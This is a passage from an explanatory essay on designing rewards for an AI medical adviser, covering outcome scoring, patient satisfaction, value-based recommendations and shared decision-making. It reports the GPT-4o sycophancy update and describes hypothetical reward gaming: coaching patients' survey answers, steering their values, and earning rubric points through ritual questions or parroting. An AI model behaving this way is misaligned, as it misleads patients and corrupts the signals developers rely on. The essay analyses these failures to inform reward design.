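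The score given to death can determine whether the AI recommends A or B. Suppose that patients on A report a quality of life of 60 for four years, while patients on B report 90 for two and a half years and then die. Over four years, A totals 4 × 60 = 240. If death scores 0, B totals 2.5 × 90 = 225, and the AI recommends A. If death scores 20, B gains another 1.5 × 20 = 30 for a total of 255, and the AI recommends B. With the same patient reports, the recommendation changes from A to B once death scores more than 10.

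If death is scored as 0, multiplying a patient's rating of her own health by time has the same form as calculating a QALY. IQWiG cautions against readily calling the result a QALY, partly because a patient who rates her health is not choosing between alternatives. A patient who rates her health at 60 out of 100 has not agreed that ten years in her condition are worth six in full health.

Trial researchers sometimes avoid giving death a number by measuring the time until a patient either deteriorates or dies. Böhme and colleagues suggest a version of this in which death counts as a poor quality-of-life outcome. This keeps a treatment from scoring better when patients die, but it counts a patient whose quality-of-life score falls 15 points in March the same as one who dies in March. Researchers could instead report survival and quality of life separately and let readers weigh the two, but a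 developer who needs a single reward would still have to weigh them.

### Missing and coached answers

Patients who feel worst often stop answering. If 70 of 100 patients reply and their scores average 70, but the other 30 would have averaged 40, the true mean is 61. An AI whose unhappiest patients stopped replying would therefore appear to give better advice than it does.

Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which makes the final decision on added benefit, accepts patient-reported results only if at least 70% of patients return the questionnaire at each visit, according to Böhme and colleagues. It may also disregard the results if response rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between treatment groups. High response rates are possible, since patients in PRO-TECT completed 91.5% of their weekly surveys. But those patients had agreed to join a trial, unlike someone who asks a chatbot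 about treatment.

When patients don't answer, statisticians can estimate their answers from those of similar patients who did, as long as the two groups really are similar. A more cautious developer could count every missing answer as a bad outcome. But the AI would then lose reward when a patient recovers and doesn't bother to fill in the form, and it would have a reason to pester people who want to be left alone. How to score missing answers therefore depends partly on how much weight the developer gives to privacy.

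An adviser can also influence the answers patients do give. Just before a patient rates her fatigue, an AI might remind her how much worse it could have been. Even without such coaching, patients who know which treatment they received may report what they expected to feel. IQWiG warns of a high risk of bias in trials where patients know their treatment. The usual precaution is to have someone with no stake in the result collect and assess the answers. Developers could also hide survey dates from the AI.

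These precautions don't settle what counts as coaching. A therapist may help a patient live with chronic pain by changing how she thinks about it, and most people would call her lower pain score a success. An AI that told her to stop complaining might produce the same score. Since the two changes can look identical on the questionnaire, the developer has to decide which of them deserves a reward.

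### Outcomes and satisfaction

It is much easier to ask people whether they liked the advice than to follow their health for years, but satisfaction measures a patient's opinion of her care rather than her health. Some official definitions of patient-reported outcomes include satisfaction, but IQWiG treats it as supplementary information that cannot establish a benefit without other evidence. In a survey of 10,157 American adults, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied, but so were people whose care cost more.

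In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national American survey in which people rated their care overall and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They tracked the survival of 36,428 of the respondents for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied quarter (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). The most satisfied patients also had more hospital admissions and spent more on prescription drugs. The researchers suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments that sometimes harm them.

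Illness could explain the link instead, because sicker people may depend more on their doctors and receive more of their attention. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and earlier use of care. When they excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, the association grew stronger, with a hazard ratio of 1.44. Differences in severity that the survey didn't capture could still explain it. According to a presentation from UCLA, better care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths, and the study's estimate would imply that a good experience with a doctor is more dangerous than a major chronic disease.

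Later findings also weaken the case that satisfaction is dangerous. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* found an association between higher satisfaction and higher mortality only after a recommended statistical adjustment, and then only in women. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a study in which hospitals with higher satisfaction scores had lower death rates. Fenton's study doesn't establish that pleasing patients kills them. But if higher satisfaction can accompany higher mortality in one dataset and lower mortality in another, a developer can't use it as a substitute for health.

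### The GPT-4o update

Making user approval part of a model's reward can make the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tries to please users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI saw this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

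The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. Asking more users whether they liked the model would probably have given the same misleading result.

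An AI medical adviser would face the same pressure. A man who is afraid of surgery might tell it that he would rather wait, and agreeing with him could earn a thumbs-up within seconds. If waiting turns out badly, his symptoms may not show it for months. A reward based on his later symptoms would at least reflect the harm, but the developer would have to wait for those reports and work out how to handle patients who don't answer or who die.

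In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term ratings could catch advice that people come to regret within weeks. But for a choice like the one between A and B, they would come only from patients who were still alive and still using the product.

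## Third position: fit the advice to each patient's own values

Supporters of a third position would ask a patient before treatment what matters to her and fit the advice to her answer, because her reports on her life afterward come too late to change which treatment she had.

To choose between A and B, the adviser may only need to know whether the patient's own weight for life with A's side effects is above 0.5625. Above that figure, A gives more QALYs than B, which is fixed at 2.25. If she is sure that her weight lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the adviser doesn't need a more precise answer, but if she hesitates between 0.5 and 0.6, it does.

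### The case against a fixed goal

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues for this position by examining Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that helped doctors choose cancer treatments. It sorted the options into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival. McDougall argues that the ranking was, in effect, built on the assumption that every patient wanted to live as long as possible. A system built on that assumption would put A above B for everyone. Doctors and patients could also mistake the ranking for a purely medical finding, because nothing prompted them to notice the value judgment in it. McDougall warns that medicine could return to paternalism, with the computer rather than the doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

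McDougall calls for "value-flexible" AI, in which the patient's values shape the ranking from the start. One objection is that a ranking is only advice, and the patient can bring in her values when she discusses it with her doctor. McDougall answers that the patient would then be reacting to a list already ordered according to someone else's values. A patient who prefers B would have to argue for the lower-ranked treatment.

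Fitting advice to a patient's values can't make up for bad predictions of treatment outcomes. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) cites reports that Watson for Oncology often recommended unsafe and incorrect treatments because its developers had trained it on hypothetical patients. Asking real patients for their values would not have helped, since the system would have applied those values to incorrect predictions.

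A developer can also impose a fixed value by building a threshold into a system that seems only to report facts. Suppose an AI estimates from a breast scan that a woman has a 7% chance of cancer. Whether she should have a biopsy depends on how bad she thinks missing a cancer would be compared with having an unnecessary biopsy. If missing a cancer is k times as bad, the biopsy is the better choice when the probability of cancer is above 1 / (k + 1). A woman who puts k at 19 has a threshold of 5% and should have the biopsy, while one who puts k at 9 has a threshold of 10% and should not. A system with a built-in threshold of 5% would recommend a biopsy to both women.

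### Keeping the outcomes separate

Developers can let values vary by keeping the outcomes apart until the patient has said how much each one matters. Each treatment then has a list of scores, called a vector, instead of a single total. Here are invented scores for A and B, from 0 to 100, with higher scores better:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 80 | 50 |
| Freedom from pain | 40 | 85 |
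| Freedom from treatment burden | 30 | 75 |

The patient supplies a weight for each outcome, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum, w₁ × survival + w₂ × freedom from pain + w₃ × freedom from burden. For a patient with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, A scores 66.5 and B scores 59. For a patient with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A scores 53 and B scores 68.

For the advice to differ between these patients, the AI also has to receive the weights as an input. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, as π(a|s, w). This is the probability of action a in state s for someone with weights w. The weights vary during training, and the system learns to maximize reward under whichever weights it receives.

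Developers of a medical adviser could pair the same case with many invented patients. Recommending treatment A would earn 66.5 points for the patient who cares most about survival, but only 53 for the other patient, for whom treatment B would earn 68. A model that always recommended the same treatment would lose reward, so training would push it to use each patient's weights.

### The best treatment for every set of weights

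A patient may not be able to give exact weights, but a system can work out in advance which treatment is best for each possible set of weights. Suppose pain and burden matter equally to her, and let s be her weight on survival. From the table, A scores 80s + 35(1 − s) and B scores 50s + 80(1 − s), so the two are equal at s = 0.6. The adviser can then tell her that A suits people who give survival more than 60% of the weight and B suits people who give it less, and she only has to decide which group she belongs to.

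*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) describes an earlier method of Lizotte's for fitting treatment in several stages to a patient's values. The method finds the best plan for every possible weighting of the outcomes at once, and can also show which weightings would justify a given treatment. Like the QALY calculation, it works backward from the last decision, but it carries back the best score for every weighting instead of a single number.

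The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of options. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a paper on recommending healthier food, describes computing the full range of best policies for a large catalogue as typically infeasible. Comparing two or three treatments for a patient is a much smaller problem.

Comparing A and B under many sets of weights also raises the risk of a chance finding. With 20 sets, random variation in the trial data may make A look clearly better under one of them. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (2022) proposes confidence intervals that account for this by covering a whole set of patient preferences at once.

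### Returning more than one treatment

Laber and colleagues' own method uses no weights. For each outcome, clinicians first set a threshold, the smallest difference that would justify changing a patient's treatment if everything else were equal. The method recommends a single treatment if that treatment is expected to improve at least one outcome by its threshold without worsening another by its threshold. Otherwise it returns both treatments and leaves the choice to the people involved. Laber and colleagues call this a set-valued rule because it outputs a set of treatments. With a threshold of 10 points, it would return both A and B from the table above.

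Laber and colleagues applied the rule to CATIE, a trial of schizophrenia drugs. They compared symptoms and body mass index on percentile scales, with a threshold of five points for each. One analysis covered 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. For a typical patient, their model estimated olanzapine to be about 6.5 points better than the other drugs on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. The rule returned both options for every patient history in the data.

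Another analysis covered 56 patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms. Clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms, with little estimated difference in body mass index, so the rule recommended clozapine alone for most patients. For roughly the thinnest quarter, the predicted effect on weight exceeded five points, and the rule returned both options. The rule can therefore separate decisions that involve a real conflict from those that don't, although 56 patients are too few to establish which decisions involve one.

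The thresholds are value judgments too. If Laber and colleagues had set both at seven points, the rule would have advised a typical patient in the larger group against olanzapine, because it would have counted the eight-point difference in body mass index but not the 6.5-point difference in symptoms.

Simulations compared the set-valued rule, which can allow more than one treatment, with rules that built in one fixed trade-off. Where most patients faced conflicting effects, a slightly wrong trade-off could do nearly as much damage as always picking the worse of the treatments the set-valued rule allowed. The set-valued rule gave steadier results, but only assuming clinicians picked the best treatment from the set 75% of the time.

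A developer could reward the AI for presenting both A and B and for leaving out any treatment that is clearly worse. This would be Overton pluralism with an explicit test of which options to include. But a patient who read about both and still asked which one suited her would not have an answer.

### Estimating a patient's weights

Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) point out in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* that patients find it hard to state a trade-off between several outcomes without a good questionnaire, and that a trade-off set by experts can miss differences between patients. Statisticians have therefore built treatment rules that use simpler answers to estimate how much weight patients give each outcome.

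Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, suggest asking patients how far they agree with certain statements, or how important various activities are to them. A statistical model turns the answers into a weight between 0 and 1 for a treatment's effectiveness, and the rest goes to avoiding its toxicity. Patients answer again at each stage of treatment, because their priorities may change. In one example, a student with epilepsy who lives in a city gives up driving so that he can think more clearly. After moving to the suburbs he wants to drive again, so he accepts more side effects for better control of his seizures. Zhong and Wang have tested the method only in simulations.

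*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to estimate what a patient values and another to predict her outcomes, then combines the two in a weighted sum. This works only if her values don't help predict how the treatment will turn out once the system knows her history and her answers to its questions. That assumption would fail if patients who care most about walking also exercised more, and so recovered better, but the system never asked about exercise.

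Zitovsky and colleagues also explain that developers can't ask trial patients to compare two courses of treatment, as raters compare two chatbot answers, because each patient lives through only one. Developers could instead infer values from past treatment decisions, but *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) warns that the classical method assumes those decisions were close to optimal. An AI that used this method on the early prostate operations would have learned the urologists' values. A separate problem is that a patient's own answers may not be stable enough to train on.

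### Reward models built from conversation

A patient might say that she could live with nausea but not with being too tired to read to her grandchildren, unless the treatment offered a real chance of a cure. A language model can interpret that exception, which would be lost if her values were reduced to three weights for nausea, fatigue and the chance of a cure. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) built a separate reward model for each person from a conversation about what that person valued.

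Each participant first commented on varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then suggested features the participant seemed to be judging by and others to consider, and the participant explained why they did or didn't matter. Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure how to classify. The resulting reward model was a language model that read the whole conversation and judged new behaviour by that participant's standards.

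In the first study, 21 people decided whether an agent picking apples in a simulated orchard was behaving respectfully. The personal reward models predicted their own participants' judgments with 68% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. A neural network trained on everyone's pooled judgments scored 48%, no better than chance, because people meant different things by respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each considered seven features.

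In the second study, nine people responded to moral dilemmas involving a driverless car. Reflection raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but this time a network trained on the pooled answers reached 77%. The participants agreed with one another more often than in the orchard study, so data from other people helped. Personal reward models are therefore most useful where people differ widely, as they do over A and B.

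These results provide little evidence of how well the method would work in medicine. Both studies were small, neither included a medical decision, and the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A reward model with 68% accuracy would misjudge almost one recommendation in three.

Several participants also revised their definition of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. A patient might welcome such suggestions as a chance to think, or they might unduly influence her. If the same AI helps her form her values and then earns reward for satisfying them, it can earn more reward by leading her toward values that are easy to satisfy. Developers could reduce this risk by using one model for the conversation and another for the advice, and by having her approve a written summary of her values before she sees a recommendation.

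### Preferences that don't add up

Weighted sums can miss a compromise that a patient would want. Suppose treatment C scores 62 for survival and 55 for both freedom from pain and freedom from burden. It scores higher than B for survival and higher than A for the other two outcomes, yet no set of weights gives it the highest total of the three. A has a higher total for patients who care mostly about survival, and B has a higher total for everyone else.

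But a patient might judge each treatment by its worst feature, because one unbearable problem would spoil everything else. The lowest scores are 30 for A, 50 for B and 55 for C, so she should take C. An AI trained on weighted sums would never recommend C to her. Laber and colleagues doubt that a weighted sum can describe every patient's preferences, and most participants in Blair and colleagues' study combined features using conditions and priorities.

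Defenders of value-flexible AI can reply that the reward does not have to be a sum. It could be the lowest score, or a judgment by a model that has read the patient's explanation. This answers the objection in principle, but the system then has to find out both which formula fits the patient and which numbers to put into it. A sum of three products is also much easier for her doctor to check than a language model's reading of a conversation.

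### Limits that no weight expresses

Some patients rule out an outcome entirely. Suppose a man refuses any risk of permanent dependence on a ventilator, and the system records this as a weight of 0.9 on avoiding it and 0.1 on survival. An operation with a 5% risk of that outcome scores 95 for avoiding it and 95 for survival, so its weighted total is 95. A treatment without the risk scores 100 and 10, so its total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. The system therefore recommends the operation, even though it carries a risk he has refused.

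A better approach would remove the options the patient refuses before scoring the rest. Zitovsky and colleagues' method already limits the choice to treatments that a patient's medical history allows, and developers could add the patient's own refusals in the same way. This suits a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions, since the refusal concerns a specific act. A refusal of ventilation is harder to apply because many operations carry a small risk of it, and taking the refusal literally might leave the patient with no treatment. The adviser would have to ask how small a risk the patient could accept, and the patient would still have to make a trade-off to answer.

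Other patients rank outcomes by importance instead of setting a limit. Petit, Biau and Porcher (2025), in *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment*, develop treatment rules for outcomes ranked this way. The basic idea is to compare results on the most important outcome first and consider the next only if there is a tie. A patient who puts survival first may still not want an extra week of life to outweigh a year of pain, so she or her doctor has to say how small a difference counts as a tie.

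### Alice, Bob and the missing justification

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a patient needs more than a recommendation that fits her values. Their example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Her doctor thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an algorithm that maximises QALYs recommends palliative care. The algorithm gives better results than doctors on average but can't explain its recommendation.

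Alice wants to live until the birth and the algorithm maximises QALYs, but Bob can't tell from that difference alone whether to ignore its recommendation of palliative care. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive for six months, or that it would cause more suffering than she could stand. In either case she might prefer palliative care herself. If Bob doesn't know the reason for the recommendation, he may follow it when chemotherapy would have let Alice live until the birth, or ignore it and put her through chemotherapy for nothing.

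Value-flexible AI would let Alice state her preferences first. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that a form covering every relevant event would be too long to be practical, while a short standard form would miss some. Her priorities could also change suddenly if she learned that her daughter was pregnant. This objection is strongest against a fixed list of outcomes. An adviser that asked "Is there anything you especially want to be there for?" could add the birth to the list and compare Alice's chances of living to see it under each treatment.

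Even then, Alice would not know why the recommendation suited her. Muralidharan and colleagues compare this to a doctor who says "Trust me" to a patient he has known for thirty years. The doctor may be right, and the patient may have good reason to believe him, but he has still taken the decision away from her.

They propose adding a second model, in an approach they call Justifiable AI, to set out which facts and values would support the recommendation. In Alice's case, its argument might be that chemotherapy would add only six months of life and make her moderately less comfortable. Bob can check the facts, and Alice can answer that she wants those six months. The system is hypothetical, and the second model's argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation.

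That freedom is also a weakness, because a language model can make a plausible case for whatever it has to defend. GPT-4's growth-hormone letters, for example, used the same bone age to argue both for and against treatment. Asking the model for the best case for each option would make a one-sided argument easier to spot. Alice could then see what she would have to value to choose chemotherapy or to refuse it.

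### Correcting a belief without overriding a value

A patient's wish may rest on a factual mistake. Suppose a woman gives life on A a weight of 0.5 because she expects to spend those four years in bed, and that weight is low enough for the system to recommend B. In fact, most patients on A can go out and see friends. Her 0.5 combines a belief about what life on A is like with a judgment of how much she would mind it, and only the belief is wrong.

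Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, propose a guide in which the clinician first checks that the patient understands her illness, then explores her values, reviews the options and helps her find the one that fits best. They had not yet tried the guide in practice, but an AI could follow the same order. It would ask the woman what she expects life on A to be like, tell her where the evidence differs from her expectations and how certain it is, and then ask for her weight again. If she raises it to 0.6, the recommendation changes to A. If she keeps it at 0.5 because she can't bear constant nausea, the recommendation remains B, and the system should accept her answer.

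Zitovsky and colleagues' method makes this easier because it stores predictions and weights separately. New evidence about A changes the predicted outcomes but not the patient's weights. In training, developers would need to reward the AI for describing A to her accurately, whatever she then decides. If they rewarded it for changing her mind, it would learn to treat her disagreement as an error.

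Some patients' beliefs about risk are harder to separate from their values. Zhong and Wang mention patients with a history of opioid addiction who choose a weaker painkiller for fear of relapse. An adviser can tell such a patient how often people in his position relapse, and the risk may be lower than he thought. He may still prefer the weaker painkiller, even if it leaves him in more pain, because he remembers what addiction did to his family and does not want to risk relapsing at all.

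## Fourth position: judge how the decision is made, not which option is chosen

Supporters of shared decision-making judge advice by whether the patient understood the options, had a say in the discussion and was free to choose. On this view, two patients who choose different options may both have had good advice. A patient who chooses one option because nobody mentioned the other has had bad advice, even if her choice happens to suit her.

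A developer who adopts this definition doesn't have to assign scores to death and to life with A's side effects, or turn the patient's values into weights. The reward can also be calculated as soon as the conversation ends, whereas a reward based on survival or symptoms can take years.

### Four kinds of doctor

There is more than one idea of what a good medical conversation looks like. Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, described four, which differ mainly in how they treat the patient's values:

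| Model | The patient's values | What the doctor does about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The same as the doctor's | Picks one and presents the facts that favour it |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Gives the facts about both and carries out her choice |
| Interpretive | Unclear or in conflict | Helps her work out what she wants and which treatment fits |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the values worth having, then leaves the choice to her |

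Their example is a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor wants her to have radiation and chemotherapy because a few hard months are worth the chance of extra years. The informative doctor lists the survival figures and the available trials. The interpretive doctor talks with her about her wishes and thinks she wants to fight the cancer but also needs time to rebuild her life. He suggests radiation without chemotherapy and asks whether he has understood her. The deliberative doctor recommends radiation and joining a chemotherapy trial, partly because the trial would help future patients.

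The woman has the same illness each time, but three of the doctors each recommend a different plan and the informative doctor recommends none. A standard for how to give advice can therefore affect which treatment people get, even if it never mentions a treatment.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model because they think autonomy requires people to examine their values, not merely act on them. They acknowledge the objection that the advice a patient gets would then depend on which doctor she sees, but reply that patients already choose doctors partly for their values. This reply is weaker for an AI, since a single model may advise millions of people who don't know which values its training favoured.

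The interpretive model seems a better fit, but doctors who are short of time or skill may impose their own values while believing that they are describing the patient's. A sick, uncertain patient may go along with this. An AI has plenty of time, but its fluent summary of what she "really" wants may be hard for her to reject.

### Three steps in a shared decision

Emanuel and Emanuel complained that much of what people called shared decision-making was the informative model under a new name, with the doctor supplying facts and the patient supplying values. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, gave the clinician more to do. They divided the conversation into three steps, which would go like this for A and B:

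1. **Choice talk:** the clinician explains that there is more than one reasonable treatment and that the decision depends on what matters to the patient.
2. **Option talk:** the clinician finds out what she already knows and describes the benefits and harms of A and B, often with the help of a decision aid.
3. **Decision talk:** the clinician helps her think about which outcomes matter most and asks whether she is ready to decide or needs more time.

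The three steps are meant to help her move from an initial preference, which may be little more than a first reaction, to an informed one. They can take more than one visit, since she may want to talk to her family in between. *From consultation to choice*, a study of patients with gynecologic cancer, explains that a 2017 revision turned the first step into "team talk", in which the clinician invites the patient to work on the decision together.

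### The legal duty to disclose

British law already requires part of this process. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies, and she faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Complications during the birth left her son with serious disabilities. Her doctor had not told her about the risk. The doctor's policy was not to mention it, because most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.

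The UK Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told her. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. A percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because a 1% risk of a trembling hand may matter little to most people but a great deal to a violinist.

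The judges separated two parts of the doctor's job, much as decision analysts separate probability from utility. Assessing the risks takes medical expertise, but deciding which risks to run is up to the patient. A doctor can't meet the duty by overwhelming her with technical detail or getting her signature on a form. The duty has exceptions for emergencies and for information that would seriously harm her health, but a doctor may not use the second exception to prevent a choice he considers unwise.

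The ruling is about doctors rather than chatbots, but it gives developers a public test of what an adviser has to mention. An AI that recommended A without mentioning the constant side effects would fail that test.

### What researchers can measure

Researchers have several ways to check whether a decision went well without saying which option was right:

- **Knowledge:** does the patient know that A offers more time and B better health?
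- **Accurate risk perception:** if A works for 80 patients in 100, does she give a figure close to 80?
- **Decisional conflict:** on a questionnaire, how uninformed, unsupported or unsure of her own values does she say she feels?
- **Observed involvement:** how far did the clinician bring her into the decision, according to someone who watched the consultation or heard a recording?
- **Agreement between values and choice:** does the treatment she picked fit what she said mattered to her?

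*Shared Decision Making in an Integrated Mental Health and Vocational Rehabilitation Intervention* measured observed involvement with OPTION-12, a scale that turns the steps of the conversation into 12 items for an observer to score. Short questionnaires also exist for the patient and the doctor to each rate the same consultation.

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from trials of decision aids, which also help people work out what they care about. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could be general information or nothing.

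| Measure | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice agrees with informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Unsure of own values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
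| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

If 40 of 100 patients under usual care would make a choice that matched their values, a risk ratio of 1.75 means that 70 would do so with a decision aid. The confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 2.13, so the true figure could be from about 58 to 85. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates the certainty as only moderate because few of the trials reported this result. Consultations lasted about a minute and a half longer when the clinician used the aid during the visit, and no longer when the patient used it beforehand.

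The trials show that a better process leaves people better informed, but not that it leaves them better off. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024) reports that people who used an aid regretted their decisions about as much as people who didn't, and that none of the trials measured whether patients went on to have the health outcomes they had wanted. The case for judging advice by its process therefore rests mainly on respect for the patient. Elwyn and colleagues accept this. They start from the principle that self-determination is worth having and treat the trial results as further support.

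### The evidence on AI

Much less is known about AI in shared decision-making. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Shared Decision Making* (Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi, Cwintal and colleagues, 2022) searched the literature up to May 2021 and found only six publications, two of them about the same system. All the systems gave recommendations or predictions, and the reviewers found little attention to patients' values.

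More had been published by March 2024. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025) included 39 publications, ranging from trials and prediction models to interviews and conceptual essays. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mixture ruled out a pooled estimate of effect. There is therefore no figure for AI to compare with the 1.75 for decision aids.

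Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, studied 367 Taiwanese men deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. The test can catch cancer early but can also lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused harm. All the men watched a video, talked to trained staff and rated what mattered to them. Half, chosen at random, then saw a message that began "Your most likely choice is", followed by either accepting the test or reconsidering it. A machine-learning model made this prediction from the choices of similar men, and staff described the prediction as a second opinion.

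Both groups had the same education and counselling, so the trial isolates the effect of the message. The men who saw the message scored 3.77 points lower on decisional conflict, a little under half a standard deviation, and were more satisfied with their decision.

Lin and colleagues also report that the message strongly influenced what the men chose. Among men whose message predicted that they would accept the test, 50.7% did, compared with 24.2% of the control group. But the model predicted acceptance for men whose answers suggested they would accept, so the two groups already differed. A fair comparison includes everyone who saw a message. Of these 185 men, 55 accepted the test (30%), compared with 44 of the 182 in the control group (24%), and a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

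So the message made the men more comfortable, but there is no good evidence that it led them to better choices, or even different ones. This is a reason for caution about rewarding an AI for reducing decisional conflict. A patient's score on the questionnaire could fall by the same amount whether her doubts eased because she had thought the decision through or because a computer told her what people like her usually do.

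### Scoring one conversation

A process reward scores the steps a system takes rather than the result it reaches. For a conversation about A and B, a developer could turn the steps of shared decision-making into a rubric and have a person or another model award the points. The last column shows how an AI could score well without letting the patient influence anything.

| Behaviour | Points available | Points for a ritual |
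|---|---|---|
| Says that A and B are both reasonable | 1 | 1 |
| Gives length of life and side effects for both | 2 | 2 |
| Asks what she expects from each and corrects mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Asks what matters most to her | 2 | 2 |
| Uses her answer to compare A and B | 2 | 0 |
| Asks her to explain the options in her own words | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the decision to her and offers more time | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** |

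Suppose she answers that she most wants to keep working in her garden. The AI thanks her, tells her that this is clearly important, and then gives the same comparison it would have given anyone. It has asked about her values and earned 8 points out of 10 without using her answer.

The AI could earn the missing points by repeating her words. It might tell her that A would give her four summers in the garden, without considering that the side effects might keep her indoors. If it favored B, it could say that B would leave her fit enough to dig. A grader who only checked whether the AI had mentioned the garden would give full marks to both answers.

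It would be better for the grader to ask, as Di Palma and colleagues propose, whether the patient's stated priorities changed the discussion. One person did all the coding behind their framework, and nobody has yet tested it with patients, but a developer can turn the question into an experiment. Suppose two simulated patients have the same illness and the same options, but one wants to garden and the other wants to see her grandson finish school in three years. The AI should discuss with the first how far option A's side effects would limit her, and tell the second that option B is expected to give her only two and a half years. If the AI's answers to the two patients are interchangeable, the grader should give it no credit for asking about their priorities.

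If training rewarded any difference in advice between patients with different priorities, the AI would learn to invent contrasts even when those priorities point to the same treatment. The developer therefore has to pick pairs of patients who should get different advice, which requires some idea of what good advice to each of them would contain.

### Aligning an AI with its role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a general argument that supports this approach. It says developers should align each system with the standards that suit its role, instead of treating people's preferences as the target of training. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

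Part of their argument is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and may not have a complete set of preferences for hard choices. Someone buying groceries usually knows how much extra she would pay for better quality, so a single score can represent what she wants. Choosing between treatments A and B may be different. Suppose a patient can't decide, and her doctor then finds that B would give her an extra week. If she still can't decide, no pair of scores can describe her preferences, because equal scores would mean that the extra week makes her prefer B, and unequal scores would mean that she already preferred one treatment.

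Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that with a choice like this, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best. It also respects her values, leaves room for them to change and doesn't manipulate them.

Supporters of this position add that developers already train on standards of this kind, though they don't describe it that way. A rater who compares two chatbot answers is usually judging which one is more helpful or truthful, not which one she would want in her own life. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the raters' judgments are fixed on the day developers collect them.

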